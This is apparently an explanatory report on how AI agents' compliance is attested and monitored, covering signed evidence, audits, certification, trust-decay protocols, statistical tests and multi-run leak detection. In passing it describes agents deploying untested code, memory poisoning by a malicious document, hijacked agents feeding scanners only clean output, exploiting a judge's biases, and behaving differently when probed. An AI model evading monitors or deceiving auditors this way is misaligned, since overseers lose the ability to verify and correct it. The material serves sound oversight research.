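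3. The hub verifies the signatures with keys it registered beforehand. It rejects any statement that has expired or has a different identifier, and confirms that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. The tests must pass and cover at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two reviewers must approve, no review comment may remain unresolved, and the scan must find no critical or high-severity vulnerability.
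5. If the policy permits the deployment, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent carries the statements to the hub but cannot forge them because it doesn't have the services' keys. The identifier prevents it from reusing a statement from an earlier request.

In the published example, the testing system's statement includes the test result and the coverage figure but no hash of the tested code. The agent could therefore have one version tested and deploy another, unless the hub ties each identifier to one version of the code and every service checks that version. Zhao's condition for emails also applies here, so the approval has to cover the details that determine what the action does.

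The hub can confirm that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. Facts can also change before the agent acts. The scanner might find a new vulnerability a minute after signing, and the hub would still accept the old statement until it expired. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but requires the agent to collect statements more often. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept without measuring its speed or reliability, and expects the overhead of collecting several statements to make the method unsuitable for frequent, routine actions.

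P-7 is a simpler case of the same idea, with one precondition and one outside source, the authorization server. The mail gateway acts as the hub if it checks each grant before delivery.

### Who pays, who signs and what stays hidden

An auditor who depends on the firm could weaken all of these checks. Zhao's method does not address auditor independence, and cryptography helps with only part of the procedure. Anyone who checks a signature, a policy hash or a log root should get the same answer, but to assess coverage the auditor has to judge whether any other route for email existed and how hard to look for one. If the firm pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire them next year, the auditor has a reason not to look very hard. The client could reduce this pressure by paying for the audit itself or sharing the cost with other clients.

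Control of the keys also matters, because a firm that ran the server holding the auditor's signing key could issue its own results. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, whoever can register a new public key at the hub can impersonate a testing system or a scanner, so the team that wants to deploy software should not be able to register keys.

The relying party may also receive less information than the verifier. For example, the AI company Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its risk reports and gives outside reviewers fuller ones. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models was low, and included a long appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"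 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They concluded from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have believed all of it and still overestimated the monitoring.

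This was a fairly light review because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They assessed the company's account of its monitoring but did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions.

The terms were different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw far more non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them,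 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. These statements are compatible, but the public one sounds more certain.

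Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's record is some evidence that it is not too friendly. Besides its criticisms in October, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It then published its original and updated reviews, with a list of the differences. But this record does not show what METR would do if a harsh finding put its access at risk.

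Independence would matter less if evaluators published more evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outsiders have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She argues that they can form their own view only if the evaluator publishes its evidence and methods. Publishing them would also help outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one.

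Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, also thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are currently too imprecise to verify. The April claim is much easier to check than a claim that risk is low, because the firm and the auditor can settle the policy, the records and the decision rule beforehand. But the auditor can still see things the client cannot. For the result to be useful, the auditor would therefore need to disclose which records it saw, whether the verdict depends on anything it cannot share, and whether the firm could veto or redact the result.

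### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but it does not require a signed claim like the one the firm issued for April. After an amendment in July 2026, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
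|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, the party that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for the same period, and assign competent people to oversee the system |

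Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period. *Agentic process evidence* notes that none of these articles defines a format for an agent's session. The articles also cover a high-risk system while it operates, so they do not automatically apply to a coding agent that helped build another product.

The document agent would probably not count as high-risk if it only summarised and emailed contracts. If it did count as high-risk and the firm kept its logs for only six months, the firm could delete the last of the April logs at the end of October. If a client questioned an April email in December, nobody could recheck the verdict.

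Technical standards may eventually specify more of what logs must contain. Zhao reports that an international standard on logging for AI systems had reached its final draft by September 2026, and that a European one was awaiting approval. An IETF draft on agents' identities already lists seven minimum fields for audit records and requires the records to be tamper-evident. Those fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a verifier could not tell from a log with only these fields whether an email met P-7.

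The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, a new section on generative AI covers supervision, record-keeping, testing and continuing monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. They link it to existing rules on supervising staff and preserving business records. In their reading, a brokerage must be able to show that an agent acted under approved authority, that refused actions had no effect and that its records are complete. Attestation could help with all three, but Rhodes and Kang work for a company that developed an attestation system. They present FINRA's text as considerations for firms, and it does not require a signed compliance claim.

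A client that wants such a claim must therefore ask for it in its contract. Zhao suggests clients ask the vendor to state its claims in auditable form, and ask whether an auditor of their choice can obtain the records. The contract should also set a retention period long enough for a dispute, since the six-month minimum may run out before the client discovers a problem.

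## Point-in-time, period and continuous attestation

A client that asks for a compliance claim in its contract must also decide which dates the claim covers. A point-in-time claim covers a single date, and a period claim covers a past interval, such as April. A continuous claim covers current conduct and stays valid only while new checks support it.

Auditors of software services already distinguish point-in-time claims from period claims. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls, such as its limits on who can read customer data, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. For the document firm, a Type 1 report could confirm that the mail gateway's settings blocked emails without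 a grant on 1 April. If an administrator switched the block off on 9 April, only a Type 2 report could reveal the change, provided the auditor's tests covered that day.

The firm's April claim is a period claim. It is stricter than a typical Type 2 report because it covers every email in scope, while auditors usually test a sample. Neither the claim nor a Type 2 report covering April contains any evidence about May.

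### Certificates for agents

The certification standard AIUC-1, from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines a yearly audit with more frequent tests. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of these tests, in which outside parties look for harmful replies and replies outside the agent's scope. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version the auditor used.

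The certificate usually covers a specific product. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what the auditor examines. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

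AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would bear the losses on agents they certified too easily.

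The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, offers STAR for AI at two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and can have software validate the answers. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which adds AI controls to an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report. The programme's main page, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, gives no retesting interval or expiry date. ISO certificates of this kind normally run for three years, with a smaller audit each year. The CSA's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) introduces a guide for the ISO routes that covers how to keep a listing current. Companies can also add an AIUC-1 certificate to their entry in the CSA's public registry.

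Both schemes assess controls, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. Neither certificate establishes what the document agent sent in April.

### AgentTrust as a check on one date

AgentTrust, the open-source tool from Red Hat, tests whether an agent keeps to the skills on its agent card. It reads the card, such as the weather agent's with its single skill of looking up current conditions, and generates three kinds of test question, or probe:

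- In-scope probes ask for that skill, as in "What's the weather in Paris?"
- Out-of-scope probes ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting, which the agent should refuse.
- Near-miss probes sound similar to the skill but fall outside it, like the earlier question about last winter's snow in Boston.

A language model scores the text of each reply from 0 to 1. If the operator gives access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It builds a baseline from the tools the agent uses on in-scope probes, and a language model judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill. The record of tool calls can then lower the text score. The text scores in this table are invented.

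| Probe | What the agent does | Text score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | Calls the weather tool and reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hiking trails near Denver | Calls the weather tool and recommends trails | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weather in Tokyo | Describes the general climate without calling a tool | 0.8 | 0 |
| Schedule a meeting | Politely refuses, but calls an undeclared tool first | 1.0 | 0 |

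Red Hat calls the Denver case scope leakage. The agent used a declared tool for a request it should have refused, so AgentTrust halves the score. The Tokyo case is parametric override, because the model answered from its training although the card implies live data. The meeting case is behavioural-textual divergence, which only the trace reveals because the reply is a perfect refusal. A single call to an undeclared tool also reduces the agent's overall score to zero, whatever it did on the other probes. AgentTrust ignores tool calls that return an error, since these reflect a fault in the service.

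Because of the overall penalty, a compliant agent could score zero if the language model acting as judge wrongly decided that a legitimate tool fitted no declared skill. Red Hat acknowledges that the judge and the agent may share failings, and that an agent could exploit the judge's known biases. It reports that violations cluster around near-miss probes, such as questions about the UV index, but gives no figures for how often AgentTrust detects violations or raises false alarms.

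AgentTrust tests one question and reply at a time, so it would not detect an agent that breaks its rules only after a long conversation. The baseline is also hard to build for an agent with dozens of tools, because the in-scope probes may never prompt it to use some of them. AgentTrust assesses behaviour after it occurs, so it cannot block a violation.

### What makes a result out of date

An AgentTrust result describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including changes to the model, prompts, tools and memory.

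Replacing an agent's model can change its behaviour substantially. Suppose the firm tested two models from the same supplier in 1,000 runs each, and the agent violated P-7 in 10 runs with the first model and 60 with the second. Switching from the first to the second would raise the violation rate sixfold, even with the same prompt, tools and policy. The firm could not predict this increase from the first model's result, so it would have to test the agent again.

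A prompt change can be much smaller. If the firm told the document agent to "avoid keeping clients waiting", the agent might start sending contracts before anyone had approved them. A new tool can undermine a result even if the agent never uses it. Access to a webmail service, for example, would let the agent send email that the gateway's log does not cover.

Memory is the hardest of these to track, because it can change without any action by the firm. Suppose the agent keeps notes between tasks, and a malicious document leads it to write that Alvarez has approved all future emails to a certain address. Every later run starts with that note. The hashes of the model, prompt and tool list stay the same, so a configuration check would pass unless it also covered the notes.

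In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call point-in-time verification of agents inherently incomplete, partly because the same agent can produce different outputs from the same input.

After a change, the firm may need to repeat only some of its tests. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the operator can show which parts the change does not affect. After a model swap, the firm should repeat its behavioural tests and remeasure its judge's error rates, but it does not need to recheck that all email passes through the gateway.

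### Continuous schemes

AEGIS rechecks agents every second, but only for the computing centre that runs it. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make an agent's permissions, or its standing with other parties, depend on recent evidence.

#### Attesting again within a connection

Software usually communicates over the internet through Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that encrypts a connection and lets each side check the other's identity. If the client's server checks the document agent's configuration when they connect at 9:00 and the connection stays open all day, the firm could replace the model at noon without the client's knowledge. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, set out two requirements for this situation:

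- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to obtain fresh evidence about the platform and the agent's current state, tied cryptographically to that connection.
- The method should not always require the two sides to set up a new connection.

Tying the evidence to the connection prevents the firm from passing on valid evidence from a different machine. Jiang and Wang also recommend that evidence expire after a set time, and that expiry or a relevant change trigger a new check. However, they specify no mechanism, so nobody could implement the draft as it stands. The draft covers the agent's models, tools, policies and runtime context, but does not require a record of the agent's actions. This version was an individual IETF draft, intended to be informational, that expired on 17 May 2026.

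#### Trust that decays

Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes that independent scanners measure an agent's behaviour and sign the results. Anyone who deals with the agent uses these results to calculate a trust score T between 0 and 1. Between results, the score decays:

T(t) = T(t₀) · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the time of the last result and λ is the rate of decay. At the default rate of 0.001 per second, with no unusual activity on the network, the score halves about every 11.6 minutes. An agent with a perfect score would fall below 0.7, the threshold for "trusted", in about six minutes and below 0.4, the threshold for "quarantined", in about 15. An agent that repeatedly misses scans is penalised further. One that sends no signed heartbeat for five minutes becomes "suspect" at once, unless it has announced maintenance.

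The default settings require very frequent scans. Suppose three scanners each examine the agent every five minutes and find nothing wrong. The score decays by about 26 per cent in that time, and each clean scan adds at most 0.05, so the score settles below 0.6 and the agent never stays trusted. If each scanner ran every minute, the score could reach the maximum. Pelto allows slower decay for agents that are rarely active, which would suit an agent that sends a few emails a day.

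A more serious problem is that the agent submits the text that the scanners measure. A hijacked agent could submit its ordinary summaries and leave out an email to the press. Pelto requires a small amount of computation for each scan to discourage agents from submitting large amounts of meaningless text, but an agent could still submit only its good work. Pelto also lets each scanner choose how to measure behaviour, provided it publishes its method. The draft was intended to become a standard, but this version expired on 6 October 2026.

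#### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes ACCA, a system that connects an agent's trust score to what the agent may do. The operator sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and ACCA determines how much of that authority the current evidence justifies. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, a test of a trading agent in a calm market may have a valid signature but no longer apply when prices become volatile, even though the agent has not changed.

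When such a change occurs, ACCA takes these steps:

1. It looks up which evidence depends on whatever changed.
2. It reassesses that evidence and the claims it supports.
3. It applies the operator's policy to work out the agent's new authority, which may be smaller or larger but never exceeds the ceiling.
4. If the authority has changed, it increases a version number called the epoch.

The epoch covers actions that have been approved but are still queued. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The checkpoint that protects the final action rejects the order because it was approved under epoch 41, and the agent must request approval again. For the document agent, a model update could reduce its authority from sending emails to drafting them, and the gateway would then reject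 any email still in the queue.

ACCA can find affected evidence only if someone has declared what that evidence depends on. If the firm never recorded that its behavioural tests apply to one version of the model, replacing the model would not trigger a reassessment. ACCA is a preprint from November 2026, not a draft standard. Shajari tested it only in trading, using scripted scenarios and a simulated broker.

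### The declared policy and the agent's own past

ACCA can draw on several kinds of evidence about behaviour, and what they establish depends on the standard of comparison. P-7 is a declared policy. NBTP instead compares an agent with its own established pattern, known as a behavioural baseline. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, similarly propose a behavioural fingerprint, which tracks an agent's performance over time, to expose an owner who secretly replaces the registered model. The two standards can give opposite answers:

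| What the document agent does | Under P-7 | Compared with its past |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a contract to the press without a grant every Friday, as it has since its first week | Violation | Normal |
| Starts sending approved contracts to a new client in Japan at night | Compliant | Unusual |
| Pastes a whole folder into the body of an email for the first time | Compliant | Unusual |

The pasted folder is a good reason to keep a baseline as well as a policy, because P-7's author failed to anticipate this harmful conduct. But an unusual action is not necessarily a violation, and a client cannot tell from a report of "normal" behaviour whether the agent followed any particular rule. Pelto accepts this limit and says that operators without validated data on normal behaviour must present their results as risk indicators and may not use them as the only reason to cut off an agent.

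A baseline that keeps updating can also miss slow changes, which researchers call drift. Suppose the firm raises an alarm whenever the agent's weekly outgoing data exceeds the average of the previous four weeks by 25 per cent. If the volume grew by 5 per cent every week, it would stay about 13 per cent above that average and never set off the alarm. After a year it would be more than 12 times the original volume. A fixed limit in a declared policy would catch this. The firm could also freeze the baseline, but then every legitimate change in its business would eventually look suspicious. It would also need a new baseline after a model swap, since the old one describes a different model.

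### What a series of clean runs can show

An auditor who checks every April email can report the result for April without statistics, but statistics are necessary when the firm tests only a sample of runs or uses past runs to predict future ones.

Zhou's calculation for replayed models also works for an agent's runs, provided that the runs are independent. If none of n runs violates the policy, the highest violation rate p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

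p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For an agent that makes 10,000 runs a day:

| Clean runs in the test | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A firm with 3,000 clean runs and no failures could therefore still have ten violations a day. If it found one violation in the 3,000 runs, the upper limit would rise from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 16 violations a day. The same formula applies to false alarms. AEGIS raised none on 42 benign actions, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent.

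These figures assume that the firm chose n before testing began. If it kept testing until it had a long enough clean stretch and reported only that stretch, the formula would not apply.

### Checking after every run

A continuous monitor checks the results after every run, so n can't be fixed beforehand. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable here because repeating them raises the chance of a false alarm. If the firm tested each day's runs separately with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days would be 64 per cent.

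A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It measures how much better one explanation fits the results than another. Suppose the firm can tolerate a violation rate of 0.1 per cent but wants to know if the rate has risen to 1 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. A violation is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so each violation multiplies the ratio by 10. Each compliant run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After k violations in n runs:

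L = 10ᵏ × (0.99/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The firm raises an alarm if L reaches 20. With violations on runs 100, 200 and 300, the ratio develops as follows:

| After run | Violations so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 16.7 |
| 299 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 68 |

The alarm comes at run 300. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the firm would typically need a few hundred runs to detect it, which an agent doing 10,000 runs a day would complete in less than an hour.

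Frequent checks don't increase the chance of a false alarm above 5 per cent, because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, one run in 1,000 multiplies the ratio by 10 and the other 999 multiply it by 0.99/0.999. On average, this leaves it unchanged:

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

A gambler who starts a fair game with one pound and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 pounds would finish with more than one pound on average. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the gambler counts the money. The game is fair if the true violation rate is 0.1 per cent and unfavourable if it is lower, so the limit applies in both cases.

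But a long clean history makes the test slow to react. After 3,000 clean runs, L is so small that it would take 14 violations in quick succession to reach 20. The firm should reset L to 1 whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools. Each reset adds a false-alarm chance of up to 5 per cent, so with ten independent resets in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40 per cent.

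### Where independence fails

Test runs often vary less than one would expect from their number. If the firm repeated 30 tasks 100 times each to get its 3,000 runs, and the agent's compliance depended mainly on the task, the sample would be closer to 30 runs than to 3,000. The violation rate could then plausibly be as high as about 9.5 per cent of tasks, rather than 0.1 per cent of runs.

Violations can also cluster. One malicious document might cause several unapproved emails in the same hour, and a false note in the agent's memory might affect every run until someone deletes it. The likelihood ratio is reliable only if the chance of a violation stays at or below 0.1 per cent whatever happened in earlier runs. If two violations from the same document fell within the first 100 runs, the ratio would reach about 41 and set off the alarm, even if the average over the year was 0.1 per cent. The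 firm would want to know about that document, but it shouldn't conclude that the agent's general violation rate had risen to 1 per cent. Grouping the runs that used the same document and counting each group once would give a fairer test.

Attackers choose when to act. One who had studied the agent could wait until the tests ended, so 3,000 clean runs without an attack would be little evidence of how the agent behaves under attack.

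The ratio also depends on how violations are counted. A language-model judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant actions would raise the ratio above 20 even if the agent never violated the policy. The firm should therefore count only violations that a person or a deterministic monitor has confirmed, or set both rates to allow for the judge's errors. For P-7, the monitor can count unapproved emails directly from the gateway's log and the log of grants.

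## What complete and truthful evidence still cannot show

Suppose the firm's April records contain every action the agent took, nobody has altered or invented an entry, and an honest monitor has applied P-7 correctly. The client then knows that a signed-in person approved every attachment and its recipient before the agent sent it. The client still doesn't know whether any of those emails did harm, or how the agent would behave in a situation that didn't arise in April.

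### Compliance and safety

Suppose Alvarez approves ten documents for a client, and one of them is another client's settlement offer that someone filed in the wrong folder. The grant names the recipient and the document's hash, so the agent complies with P-7 when it sends the offer. Rhodes and Kang accept the same limit for Proof of Execution. If a contract authorises harmful actions, an execution that carries them out can pass every check. A verdict that the agent complied with P-7 also does not show that the firm met its legal duty of confidentiality.

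After such an accident, the verdict still helps the firm work out whether the agent skipped the approval step or a person approved the wrong file. Once the firm has ruled out a skipped step, it can change the rule, for example by having the gateway compare the client number in each document with the recipient. But the records do not reveal a gap in the policy until someone thinks to look for it, so people have to search for harms the policy would allow when they write it.

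### Narrowed claims

An operator can also choose a claim that its agent will pass. P-7 is already narrower than "a person approves every external email", and the firm could narrow it further. Suppose in May the agent sends 1,000 external emails, 400 with attachments. An administrator switches off the gateway's check for a day, and the agent sends three unapproved attachments to journalists.

| Claim for May | Emails covered | Verdict |
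|---|---|---|
| A person approved every external email | 1,000 | Contradicted |
| Every external email with an attachment met P-7 | 400 | Contradicted |
| Every email with an attachment to a client met P-7 | 310 | Supported |

A firm can choose a precise and true claim about its agent because it already knows the logs support it. Fixing the claim before the auditor reads the records does not prevent this, because the firm can read its own logs first and then propose the version that passes.

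The client can prevent this by settling the claim in the contract before the month begins. It can also ask the auditor to report how many emails the claim covers and how many external emails the agent sent in total. A client who reads "310 of 1,000" will probably ask about the other 690. Zhao's worksheet also helps, because it puts the operator's public statement next to the narrower claim. Zhao advises operators to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim.

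### Properties of several runs

P-7 applies to each run separately, but some promises concern how an agent's runs compare with one another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave these promises a formal definition. A trace property P is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. If T is the set of all traces the system can produce, then:

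the system satisfies the trace property P if T ⊆ P

the system satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H

Some policies cannot be checked by looking at a single run. One example is a promise that the mean response time over all runs is at most one second. A run with a three-second response is acceptable if enough other responses are fast. Another example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe.

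Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, show how an agent could violate a promise of this kind. A scheduling assistant may disclose which slots in its user's calendar are free, but not why the others are busy. Consider two possible runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
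| Secret reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each offer is legitimate because both slots are free. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has a confidential interview. The rule against this is:

for all runs t and t′: if request(t) = request(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

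Runs A and B together violate the rule. A monitor with access only to run B can compare that run only with itself, so the offers always match and every single run passes. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of such a rule, however capable it is.

Nine language models also judged runs like these, in ten scenarios repeated three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for a harmless version. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

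The researchers constructed this leak, so the test does not show how often real agents leak secrets this way. They found no such leak in 80 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7 per cent. Their first analysis had reported one because it counted a word that was phrased differently in the two conditions, although the slots offered were identical.

### What a second run can recover

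The firm's records for April will rarely contain two runs that differ only in the secret, because each slot was busy for only one reason. An auditor can create the missing run by repeating a task and changing only the secret.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much this helps. In the main test, an assistant told a customer a personal detail, and a monitor had to decide whether the detail belonged to that customer or had leaked from another. Both were equally plausible, so a monitor that saw only one response could only guess. The assistant was then run again with another customer's data changed. If its answer changed too, there was a leak. The scores average the share of leaks caught and the share of clean responses approved, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

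| What the language models had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a model to imagine a second run did not help, because the model usually repeated the value it had already seen. A real second run helped most when the model also had an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

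Some leaks are visible in a single response, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A short program with a list of valid values caught all of these, but the models scored only 60.9 per cent on average. Xu tested seven models both ways, and asking them whether the value was of the right kind raised their average score from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, so part of the failure of single-run monitors is avoidable.

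Comparison is harder when an assistant words its answers differently each time, because two texts will differ even if nothing leaked. The monitor should therefore compare only the detail itself. In Xu's test, each detail had four possible values, and k leaked values all matched by chance with probability (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹, which is one in four for two runs and one in 64 for four. As this probability fell, the models' scores rose from 88.4 to 99.3 per cent.

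This narrow comparison caught only 1.4 per cent of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4 per cent of them but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean responses. The auditor therefore needs a good idea of where a secret might appear.

If the assistant chooses between free slots at random, even a difference between two runs proves nothing. The auditor must instead compare how often each slot comes up under each secret. Xu shows that the number of reruns grows with 1/ε², where ε is the smallest difference in probability that the auditor wants to detect, so halving ε requires about four times as many reruns.

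Comparing real runs as they happen also takes a lot of memory and computation. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that the monitor must keep past traces and check each new one against them. For 10,000 runs, that could mean checking about 50 million pairs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) proposes that the monitor construct some of the traces it needs for comparison. For the scheduling assistant, a simple program could compute the correct offer from the free slots alone, and the monitor could compare each real offer with the computed one.

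A rerun also shows only how the agent behaved that time. Xu notes that a system could behave differently when it detects the probe, so the method "certifies executions rather than dispositions".

The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the secret from the part of the agent that writes the reply. If that part receives only the list of free slots, the reason for a busy slot cannot affect the offer. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra execution and gives up any benefit from the withheld information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the idea to a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Hardware measurements can help a firm that uses such a design show that it has deployed the proven software.

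### Approval and understanding

The authorization server's log shows that someone using Alvarez's account approved a recipient and an attachment at 10:02:11, but not whether Alvarez read the attachment. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot establish what the approver understood. This matters legally because a log of approvals is not evidence that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations or stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that they be able to do both.

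More detailed records, such as approval times, can sometimes rule out careful review. If Alvarez approved 40 contracts in eight seconds, nobody read them in that time. If Alvarez took ten minutes to approve one contract, there was enough time to read it, but Alvarez might have been on the phone. The firm could also insert test requests that a careful reader would refuse. If its approvers refused 18 of 20, the client would have some evidence about their general care, but not about any particular approval in April. Zhao points out that requiring a person to approve every action individually may encourage automation bias, and that an auditor can still check the scope of a batch that a person approves once.

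### Motives and written reasoning

The agent's motives are just as hard to establish. It might request approval because its prompt tells it to, or because the gateway rejected its earlier attempts to send mail without it. Both explanations fit the same trace. The difference would matter if the firm moved the agent to a mail system that did not check grants.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the firm could keep this text as evidence of motive. Its value depends on whether it includes what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduced a study that added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

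Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so one model's rate is weak evidence about another's. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases also gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A firm that kept only the answers would lose most of this evidence.

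Tests that use simple hints may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals about complicated plans, because a model can often use a simple hint without writing anything about it. METR (2025) examined hints that models could use only by working through them in writing, and found that the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the hint.

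Newer models may be harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The company says its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

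The firm should investigate if the document agent's reasoning contained a plan to avoid approval, but the absence of such a plan would be much weaker evidence of good motives. Either way, the verdict on P-7 depends only on what the agent sent.

### Situations that never arose

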